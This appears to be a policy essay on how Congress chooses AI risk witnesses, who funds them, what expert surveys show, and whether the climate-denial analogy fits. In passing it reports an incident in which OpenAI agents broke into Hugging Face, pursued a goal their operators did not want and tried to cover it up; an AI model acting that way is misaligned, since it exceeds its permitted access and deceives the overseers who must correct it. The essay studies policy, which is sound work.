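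In his opening statement in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. He expected them to have swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and feared that nobody would notice misbehaviour in time. METR had been able to investigate only one incident, with six days on OpenAI's premises, so he asked Congress to require far more openness. He also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to cut the share of their computing power used for AI research and development from about half to, for example, a tenth.

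No witness told the subcommittee that these fears were exaggerated. Gaudette came closest, saying that AI was not necessarily inventing new attacks on industrial equipment but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". Senators made the counter-argument. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that if the United States paused, China would not, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had the same worry. Hawley's demand for new regulation put him "at odds with much of his party and the White House", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

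Two House hearings in early December show how much the choice of subject matters. On 1 December the science committee's research subcommittee heard from the leaders of a drug company, a space research company and a veterans' organisation, and from the mathematician Terence Tao. The hearing's title, as listed in the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), was about how AI "is improving American lives". The next day two oversight subcommittees held a hearing on how to respond to AI-enabled cyber incidents, which the House Oversight Committee announced in *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026).

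Witnesses at the second hearing disagreed about regulation. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, said Congress "must place mandatory guardrails on frontier AI companies". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, wanted regulators to use existing laws. He said the recent incidents "trace back to human decisions", because people had designed the test environments, set the objectives and supervised the runs (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

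In September, ARI and groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute had told Senate leaders in a letter that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" (ARI, 2026). White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Chilson said regulators could create a duty to reduce "grave risks from frontier AI" if current law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm. Chilson and METR agreed that companies had contributed to the incidents by deliberately lowering safeguards during tests. Chilson and Plummer disagreed about what the law should do.

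The next hearing, on 10 December, is called "Not If, But When". The House Homeland Security Committee's page for it lists three witnesses from the cybersecurity industry and one from the AI Now Institute, which criticizes the large AI companies.

### A count of twelve panels

A count of witnesses on twelve prominent panels gives a rough idea of who has testified. Witnesses are grouped by their main affiliation at the time. "Industry" includes companies, investors and trade bodies, and Georgetown's research centre counts as a university.

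| Hearing | Industry | Universities | Think tanks, nonprofits and evaluators | Former company staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary, May 2023 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| House Science, June 2023 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Senate Judiciary, July 2023 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Senate Judiciary, September 2023 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Senate Judiciary, September 2024 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Senate Commerce, May 2025 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
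| House China committee, June 2025 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| House China committee, April 2026 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| House Homeland Security, June 2026 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Senate Homeland Security, September 2026 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| House Science, 1 December 2026 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| House Oversight, 2 December 2026 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 15 | 2 |

Industry supplied 19 of the 45 witnesses (42 percent) and most of the witnesses on four of the twelve panels. Universities supplied nine (20 percent), seven of whom testified in 2023 or 2024. Think tanks and other nonprofits then largely took the universities' place, and 13 of the 15 nonprofit witnesses appeared in 2025 or later.

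None of the twelve panels clearly paired an AI risk researcher with a dismissive witness. The two closest were the September 2024 panel, because of what Mitchell had written before the hearing, and the 2 December 2026 panel, where the dispute was about policy. On two other panels, in July 2023 and September 2026, the experts on AI itself all thought the danger was serious. Dally is the only one of the 45 witnesses who plainly dismissed the danger.

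These numbers are tentative. Twelve panels are a small part of the total, since the Judiciary Committee alone had held five AI hearings by July 2023 and Congress held four in a single week of September 2025. The selection favours hearings that attracted attention or dealt with extreme risks, and it leaves out most of those on jobs, privacy, children or copyright. A researcher who coded every answer in the question periods might also find dismissive remarks that the opening statements don't contain, and the varied June 2023 House panel is a likely place to find them. The absence of a true pairing therefore suggests that committees rarely set one up, but it is weaker evidence that none has ever occurred.

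### What dismissive witnesses argue

People who want members to worry less about an AI catastrophe make some arguments about the size or timing of the danger and others about what Congress should do.

| Argument | Who has made it or something close to it | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable AI is science fiction | Dally, 2023 | Risk |
| Human-level AI is far off | Marcus, 2023 | Risk |
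| Present harms matter more | Mitchell, in her 2023 statement | Partly risk, partly priorities |
| Regulation would hand the lead to China | Mahnken, 2025; Ernst, as a senator, 2026 | Policy |
| Existing law can deal with it | Chilson, 2026 | Policy |
| State laws would stifle innovation | Thierer, Frazier and Bray, 2025 | Policy |

Only the first is dismissive by itself. It was also easier to defend in 2023, before a large group of agents had pursued a goal their operators did not want and tried to cover it up. A defender of Dally could still argue, as Chilson does, that people set up the test and could have done so more carefully. That is a good argument for holding OpenAI responsible, but it is less reassuring about control, because the people who designed the test did not expect the result.

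Marcus believes human-level AI is far off but still wants strict rules now. That view of the timing has quickly lost support. Hobbhahn told the September 2026 hearing that leading laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, and Kokotajlo said AI already writes almost all the code at such companies. If either claim is roughly right, a law that takes three years to write would arrive too late. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican who questioned Chilson and Plummer in December, drew the opposite lesson from the same speed, doubting that a rule that takes two or three years to develop would still fit the technology.

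A witness can discuss discrimination, surveillance or fraud without dismissing catastrophic risk, as Hartzog did in 2023. Such testimony becomes dismissive only when the witness says that worrying about catastrophe takes attention away from these harms. Whether it does is an empirical question, and on several panels the same proposals, such as independent testing and whistleblower protections, would have addressed both kinds of risk.

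The argument about China is the most common of the six and has the least to do with the danger itself. Someone can think that advanced AI might escape human control and also that it would be worse for China to build it first. Krishnamoorthi seemed to think both. But the argument depends on the factual assumption that Beijing would let dangerous systems run freely while the United States held back. Gallego challenged this in September 2026, asking why a government that had severely restricted the internet and social media was "just going to allow AI rogue agents to go crazy" in its own economy. Nobody on the panel had been invited as an expert on Chinese policy, so senators left with two guesses about it.

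### The money behind AI witnesses

A company witness's employer is usually clear, but details of pay and ownership can matter too. When Senator John Kennedy questioned him in May 2023, Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance. In late 2024 he mentioned having a tiny indirect stake through an old investment fund. The stake was minor compared with his reputation and influence, which also depended on OpenAI's success, but senators had asked so that they could judge his interests.

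Think tanks' finances are much harder for a member to see. Brookings has long listed large technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, among its donors, and Google has named R Street among the organisations it supports. Neither fact shows that a company influenced Turner Lee's or Thierer's testimony, and Thierer had been arguing against technology regulation for decades. But the House's disclosure rule did not require either of them to list such donations.

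Most of the money on the other side comes from philanthropy. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and has made large grants to several institutions whose staff have testified.

| Recipient | Grant | Witness from the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million to start it in 2019 | Dewey Murdick, 2023; Toner, 2024 |
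| RAND Corporation | More than $15 million in 2023, for work on AI and biosecurity | Jason Matheny, 2023 |
| Russell's research centre at Berkeley | About $5.6 million to start it in 2016 | Russell, 2023 |

Critics have objected most to money that reaches congressional staff. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had put nearly $3 million into the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies and helps pay them. Critics said the fellows would steer Congress towards speculative disasters and away from harms such as biased algorithms. They also said licensing would protect leading companies from smaller rivals, and pointed out that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Horizon denied directing its fellows' policy work.

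The concern is reasonable, because staff help to choose witnesses and write members' questions. It would be stronger with evidence that a fellow had kept a dissenting witness off a panel. The grant to Russell's centre did not buy his opinion, because he was warning publicly about superintelligent machines by 2014, two years before it was made. The money did give him colleagues and students, and probably a larger audience.

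Evaluators have a different conflict of interest. METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free computing credits and depends on the companies for access to their models. Apollo Research has worked jointly with OpenAI. Such organisations might soften their criticism to keep their access. Painter's testimony about OpenAI's agents was still critical, but Kokotajlo's complaint about the six-day visit shows how much the company could control.

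Election spending is now larger than any of these grants. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation. Brad Carson, a former congressman who has led ARI, helped found the Public First network. When Plummer called for mandatory guardrails in December, a member of Congress who saw only ARI's name on the witness list would not have known that its leader had also helped build a campaign operation with Anthropic's money.

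AI companies and their investors fund both sides of the debate over AI regulation. A member of Congress who knew only that a witness had industry funding could not infer whether the witness would ask for stricter rules or fewer rules. The member would also have to ask which company provided the money.

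## What the climate record predicts for AI risk panels

A committee that seats an AI risk researcher beside a witness who dismisses the risk may give members a fair or badly distorted sample of expert opinion, depending on how AI experts are divided. This is true no matter who pays the witnesses. Several teams have surveyed AI experts since 2023, and the results range from mild concern to alarm, largely because the teams asked different people different questions.

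### What surveys of AI experts have found

The most quoted figures come from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, which focuses on existential risk. The group invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that some questions told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task.

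The choice of respondents matters at least as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard audience's answers to nearly the same question about human extinction. The median answer before the event was about 50 percent, ten times the AI researchers' figure.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, distrust questions that ask for a probability, because they think such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In mid-2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. About 7.6 percent started the survey, and the analysis covers 4,260 people, or roughly 4 percent of those invited.

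For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading AI conference, and got 111 replies. About ten came from AI safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through an AI safety fellowship.

Three more groups answered in 2026. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk, and its organisers warn that such people have usually already decided the danger deserves their attention. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the answers from May and June of a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records.

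| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | The one thing about AI that worries you most | Malicious use 11%, alignment and control 4%, existential risk 3% |
| Field, 2025 | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agree |
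| Field, 2025 | Are catastrophic risks from advanced AI generally overstated? | 43% agree |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, range 5% to 95% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 (experts only) | Chance by 2100 that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
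| Noetel, 2026 | Chance of catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks | Above 5% for all 24 |

The 3 percent figure comes from a question about people's greatest worry, so it is weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

Noetel's figures need similar care. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that the experts counted either a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts saw a one-in-four chance that, with rapid AI progress, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach at least $93 billion by 2031, so a bad year for online fraud could come close to counting as a catastrophe.

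Medians also don't show how widely estimates vary. According to a reader's comment on the safety leaders' survey, the middle 90 percent of estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 in an earlier forecasting tournament ran from about one in a million to 37 percent. Among well-known researchers, Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at less than 0.01 percent.

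### Why the experts disagree

Field found that respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw future AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off if it misbehaved, and that others exaggerated the danger. The rest expected advanced AI to act more like an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself.

People in the "tool" cluster knew less about AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will share some sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field infers that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That may help, but skepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since someone who finds the danger implausible has little reason to read about it. The most worried respondents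 knew slightly less about machine learning engineering.

People also disagree about timing. In Field's sample, 42 percent agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27 percent thought existing methods could produce it. Those answers predate most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, and the same people might answer differently today.

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to explain their forecasts, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into adopting protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity. This is partly a political question, on which computer scientists have no special authority, so a committee might learn more from a historian of industrial accidents than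 from another AI professor.

### When pairing witnesses is fair

A committee can test a panel for false balance by stating one claim precisely and comparing the share of experts who reject it with the share of witnesses who do. The table applies this test to a panel with one witness on each side.

| Claim | Experts who do not accept it | Witnesses who do not accept it | Over-representation |
|---|---|---|---|
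| Humans are causing global warming (climate experts, 2019) | 1.3% | 50% | 38 times |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (2025) | 23% | 50% | 2.2 times |
| Catastrophic AI risks are not generally overstated (2025) | At least 43% | 50% | At most 1.2 times |

By this measure, pairing opposing witnesses was grossly misleading on the cause of global warming by 2019. On AI, pairing somewhat overstates dissent about whether the risk deserves attention, and it is close to fair on whether people exaggerate the risk. The AI figures come from a small sample with a 10 percent response rate, but even large errors would leave them far from 1.3 percent.

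A committee can also create false balance by seating only the two extremes. A panel of Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99 percent, and LeCun, who puts it at almost nothing, would leave out the many experts in between. A panel with no sceptic, such as the Senate's in July 2023, leaves out a view that is common among experts.

The climate figure is about the cause of something that has already happened, while the AI surveys are about a future danger. The AI debate is therefore more like climate science in 1990, when a witness could stress uncertainty without being on the fringe, than climate science in 2017.

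Even a comparison with climate science in 1990 overstates how much is known about AI in one respect. Climate scientists already had well-tested physics, which Lindzen accepted, and their usual range for climate sensitivity ran from 1.5 to 4.5°C, a factor of three. The tournament estimates for AI differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, and there is no theory of intelligence comparable to the physics of carbon dioxide. On the other hand, AI researchers already have a well-documented case, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, in which AI agents worked against their operators' wishes.

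### Predictions for each link

The climate record supports the following forecasts about hearings and votes. The forecasts cover the Congress that sits from January 2027 to January 2029, unless the table gives another period. The percentages are judgements and do not come from a formula.

| Link | Prediction | Confidence | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | In the two years after the parties divide on AI safety bills, dismissive witnesses will be at least one and a half times as common under one party's chairs as under the other's | 80% | A smaller difference, or none |
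| Selection | Dismissive testimony will come from a wide circle of people | 65% | Five or fewer people give half of it |
| Funding | Most industry-funded witnesses who play down the danger will have held that view before the money arrived | 75% | Records in which payment usually comes before the change of view |
| Argument | Most witnesses who oppose strict rules will concede some catastrophic risk and dispute its size, its timing or the cost of reducing it | 85% | At least half deny the risk or do not concede it |
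| Audience | Paired witnesses will mislead committee staff more about claims that most experts accept than about claims that divide experts | 60% | An experiment with staff that finds equal effects, or none |
| Legislation | Party and local economic stakes will explain votes better than testimony | 85% | Similar members vote differently according to which witnesses they heard |

The forecast about chairs depends on a partisan split that has not fully happened. For now, a hearing's subject predicts its witnesses better than the chair's party does. Republicans chaired both the "Rogue AI" hearing in September 2026 and the December hearing on how AI improves American lives, but their witness lists were very different. The threshold of one and a half is close to the gap between Republican and Democratic Congresses in Liu and colleagues' climate data.

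Committee chairs who wanted a climate contrarian had few people to choose from, so they kept inviting the same ones. Sceptics of AI risk are much easier to find, but chairs like to invite witnesses who have already performed well, so a few fluent sceptics could still get most of the invitations.

That large supply of doubters also matters for funding. Western Fuels had to look for scientists who already doubted the mainstream view. A technology company that wants a doubter can choose among many and has even less need to change anyone's mind. This forecast may be impossible to check, because House rules do not require witnesses to list private grants, and a payment might become public years later or never.

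The forecast about argument is the safest, because witnesses such as Neil Chilson already argue this way. Outside Congress, the computer scientist Cal Newport has written that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligent AI, but he acknowledges a different danger in the title of his essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. Field's figures suggest that such mixed views are common. If 77 percent say researchers should be concerned and 43 percent say the risks are overstated, at least 20 percent must hold both views.

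Flat denial has not disappeared. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* opposes a treaty against superintelligence, arguing that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist", and treats the loss of human control as a science fiction trope. This may work in a magazine, but a witness who tried it in a hearing would have to explain the Hugging Face incident to a senator whose staff had prepared a briefing on it.

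The forecast about audiences applies Koehler's finding that paired comments mislead people mainly where experts agree. If committee staff respond the same way, a paired AI panel will mislead them most on points where experts agree, such as whether catastrophic risk deserves any attention. Confidence in this forecast is only moderate because nobody has tested the effect on committee staff, and many of them will already have firm views.

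Public support is a poor guide to whether legislation will pass. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent of likely voters in a Data for Progress poll supported a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence. In 1998 a strong majority also wanted the Senate to ratify the Kyoto treaty, but it never did. Local interests will probably outweigh any testimony for members who have large data centres in their districts or voters who hate data centres.

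Some important decisions may also bypass Congress. In June 2026 the government used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's median expert saw a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If officials can act that quickly, testimony could influence policy without affecting a vote, and the forecast about votes would not account for that influence.

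### Where the analogy is weak

Since the summer of 2026, AI developers have acted in ways the coal and oil industries never did. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says there is a real risk that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research.

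The warnings became starker in September. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, had written of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) covered a similar statement by an Anthropic researcher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for AI companies, including his own, to slow down. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

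The Global Climate Coalition's scientists criticised the contrarians only in private, whereas AI companies' employees have made their fears public. The federal government now opposes slowing AI development more prominently than the companies do. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration sees slowing down as itself a threat because, in one official's words, "the Chinese won't pause."

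This removes much of the link between industry money and dismissive testimony. It also means that a company might exaggerate the danger of its own product, a possibility that hardly arose with coal. Talk of catastrophe makes a model sound powerful, and strict licensing could burden smaller rivals. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether the call for a slowdown is a "safety pause or a strategic retreat". A company that delays a valuable model gives up revenue, which makes insincerity less likely. Anyone who alleges manufactured alarm should have to produce memos or plans that show intent, the same standard as for manufactured doubt.

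AI risk researchers also depend on funders with a point of view, mostly philanthropists, and so do some surveys. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks, supported the work. A member of Congress who would want to know about oil money behind a climate survey should want to know about this support too, though it is no reason to dismiss the finding.

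Party lines on AI are much less fixed than they were on climate by 2009. In an October 2026 poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) found concern in both parties and little sense that either would handle AI better. John McCain's retreat from cap and trade is a reason not to count on this lasting. If voters follow politicians, one party's support for AI regulation could quickly turn the other against it.

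The largest difference may be the speed of change. Climate scientists took about a decade to move from "not yet detected" to "likely", so a member could learn the subject once and stay roughly up to date. In March 2026, O'Donovan and colleagues published views that AI researchers had held in mid-2024. The Forecasting Research Institute closed its survey on 10 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that by November more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This does not prove that opinion shifted, because a preference for slowing down is not an estimate of danger, but it suggests that a count of expert opinion can be out of date before a committee prints the transcript.

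Climate contrarians and their allies had three decades to build institutions, find sympathetic members of Congress and become attached to a party. Congress may have to make decisions about AI before anything similar has time to develop, which also weakens the predictions.

### Calling doubt about AI risk "denial"

The idea that doubt about AI risk could become a political tool dates back to at least 2018, when an analysis argued that AI companies would have the money and the motive to copy the tobacco industry if regulation threatened their profits. They might also find it easier, because many of the experts best able to judge the danger build the technology, as though tobacco growers were the main researchers on lung cancer. The field also had its own tradition of doubt, because grand predictions in earlier decades had led to disappointment and funding cuts. Companies would therefore find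 sincere sceptics without having to pay them. And nobody could safely settle the argument by building a superintelligent machine and testing it.

The same analysis found only hints that this was happening. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and only two of 45 projects to build AI with general abilities dismissed the danger. The analysis also predicted that companies might voice concern in order to look responsible and avoid regulation. That prediction has better matched what the leading companies say, whatever their motives. Leading the Future's fundraising against strict regulation fits the original fear more closely, although the group spends the money openly on elections, which is different from recruiting scientists to cast doubt on a finding.

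Field compares climate and AI more directly, writing that scepticism about climate science delayed policy and that scepticism about AI safety "could be catastrophic". He adds that undue alarm would also do harm. His claim about climate policy is less certain than he suggests, because the voting record does not show that contrarian testimony decided any major climate bill.

Others object that the comparison treats an open question as settled. "Denier" made some sense for a person who rejected a finding that nearly all specialists shared. Applying it to AI implies a consensus that does not exist. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* describes people in policy discussions who apologise for sounding like sceptics before they raise a doubt. O'Donovan and colleagues go further and argue that talk of speculative disasters distracts from harms that already worry researchers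 and the public.

The objection is right about the science but less persuasive about witnesses' conduct. The climate record gives members good reasons to ask who pays each witness, whether the witness has said something different in private, and why a committee has invited the same person five times. Members can ask these questions without presuming that the witness is wrong about AI. A member who starts from "this is climate denial again" may miss a good argument.

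The label could also keep sceptics from testifying if they expect to be treated like Willie Soon. Committees would then hold more hearings at which nobody tests the warnings. That would hurt AI risk researchers too, since an estimate is more convincing once it has held up under hostile questions.

### Remedies

A short statement of how experts divide has the best evidence behind it of any change a committee could make by itself, at least for correcting people's impression of expert opinion. With AI, the difficulty is choosing which number to report. A chair who opposed regulation could truthfully announce that 3 percent of AI researchers worry most about existential risk, while one who favoured it could truthfully announce that 77 percent think catastrophic risk deserves concern. A fair statement would give several results with their dates and response rates, and say that estimates run from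 almost zero to almost certain. The Congressional Research Service could write it, which would make it harder for either party to choose the figures.

Fuller disclosure has less evidence behind it. Nobody has tested whether members judge testimony more accurately when they know who funds a witness, and the answers about energy money at the 2011 climate hearing did not reliably identify the contrarians. Still, disclosure is a small burden, and in Bramoullé and Orset's model an industry can mislead people only because they do not know who paid for a report. For AI, a useful rule would cover company grants and shares, free computing credits, philanthropic grants and ties to election groups. It should be limited to financial interests and exclude the drafts and emails that Representative Grijalva asked for in 2015.

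Members could also ask every witness for a probability, which could expose hidden disagreements, as a question about climate sensitivity does. Nobody has tested this in hearings, and witnesses who agree completely could easily give very different numbers if they have different events in mind. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, but a 1 percent chance of the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is slow.

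The committee would therefore need to define the event, the date and the assumed pace of progress in advance, and send all the witnesses the same question. Even specialists make mistakes with such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report after a reader found an error in how it presented one question, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's description of the expert panel. The committee should also allow for objections like Dietterich's by letting a witness who thinks the assumption behind a question is false say so and decline to give a number.

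Short-range forecasts would be more useful than estimates for 2100, because members could check them. It took more than twenty years of temperature records to show that Patrick Michaels's forecast of future warming was too low. At an AI hearing in January 2027, a witness could say how likely a major government is to block the release of a model by the end of 2028, and the same committee could check the outcome before its term ended. One forecast would prove little, since unlikely events sometimes happen. But a witness who returned several times, as the climate contrarians did, would build a record that members could judge without knowing any computer science.
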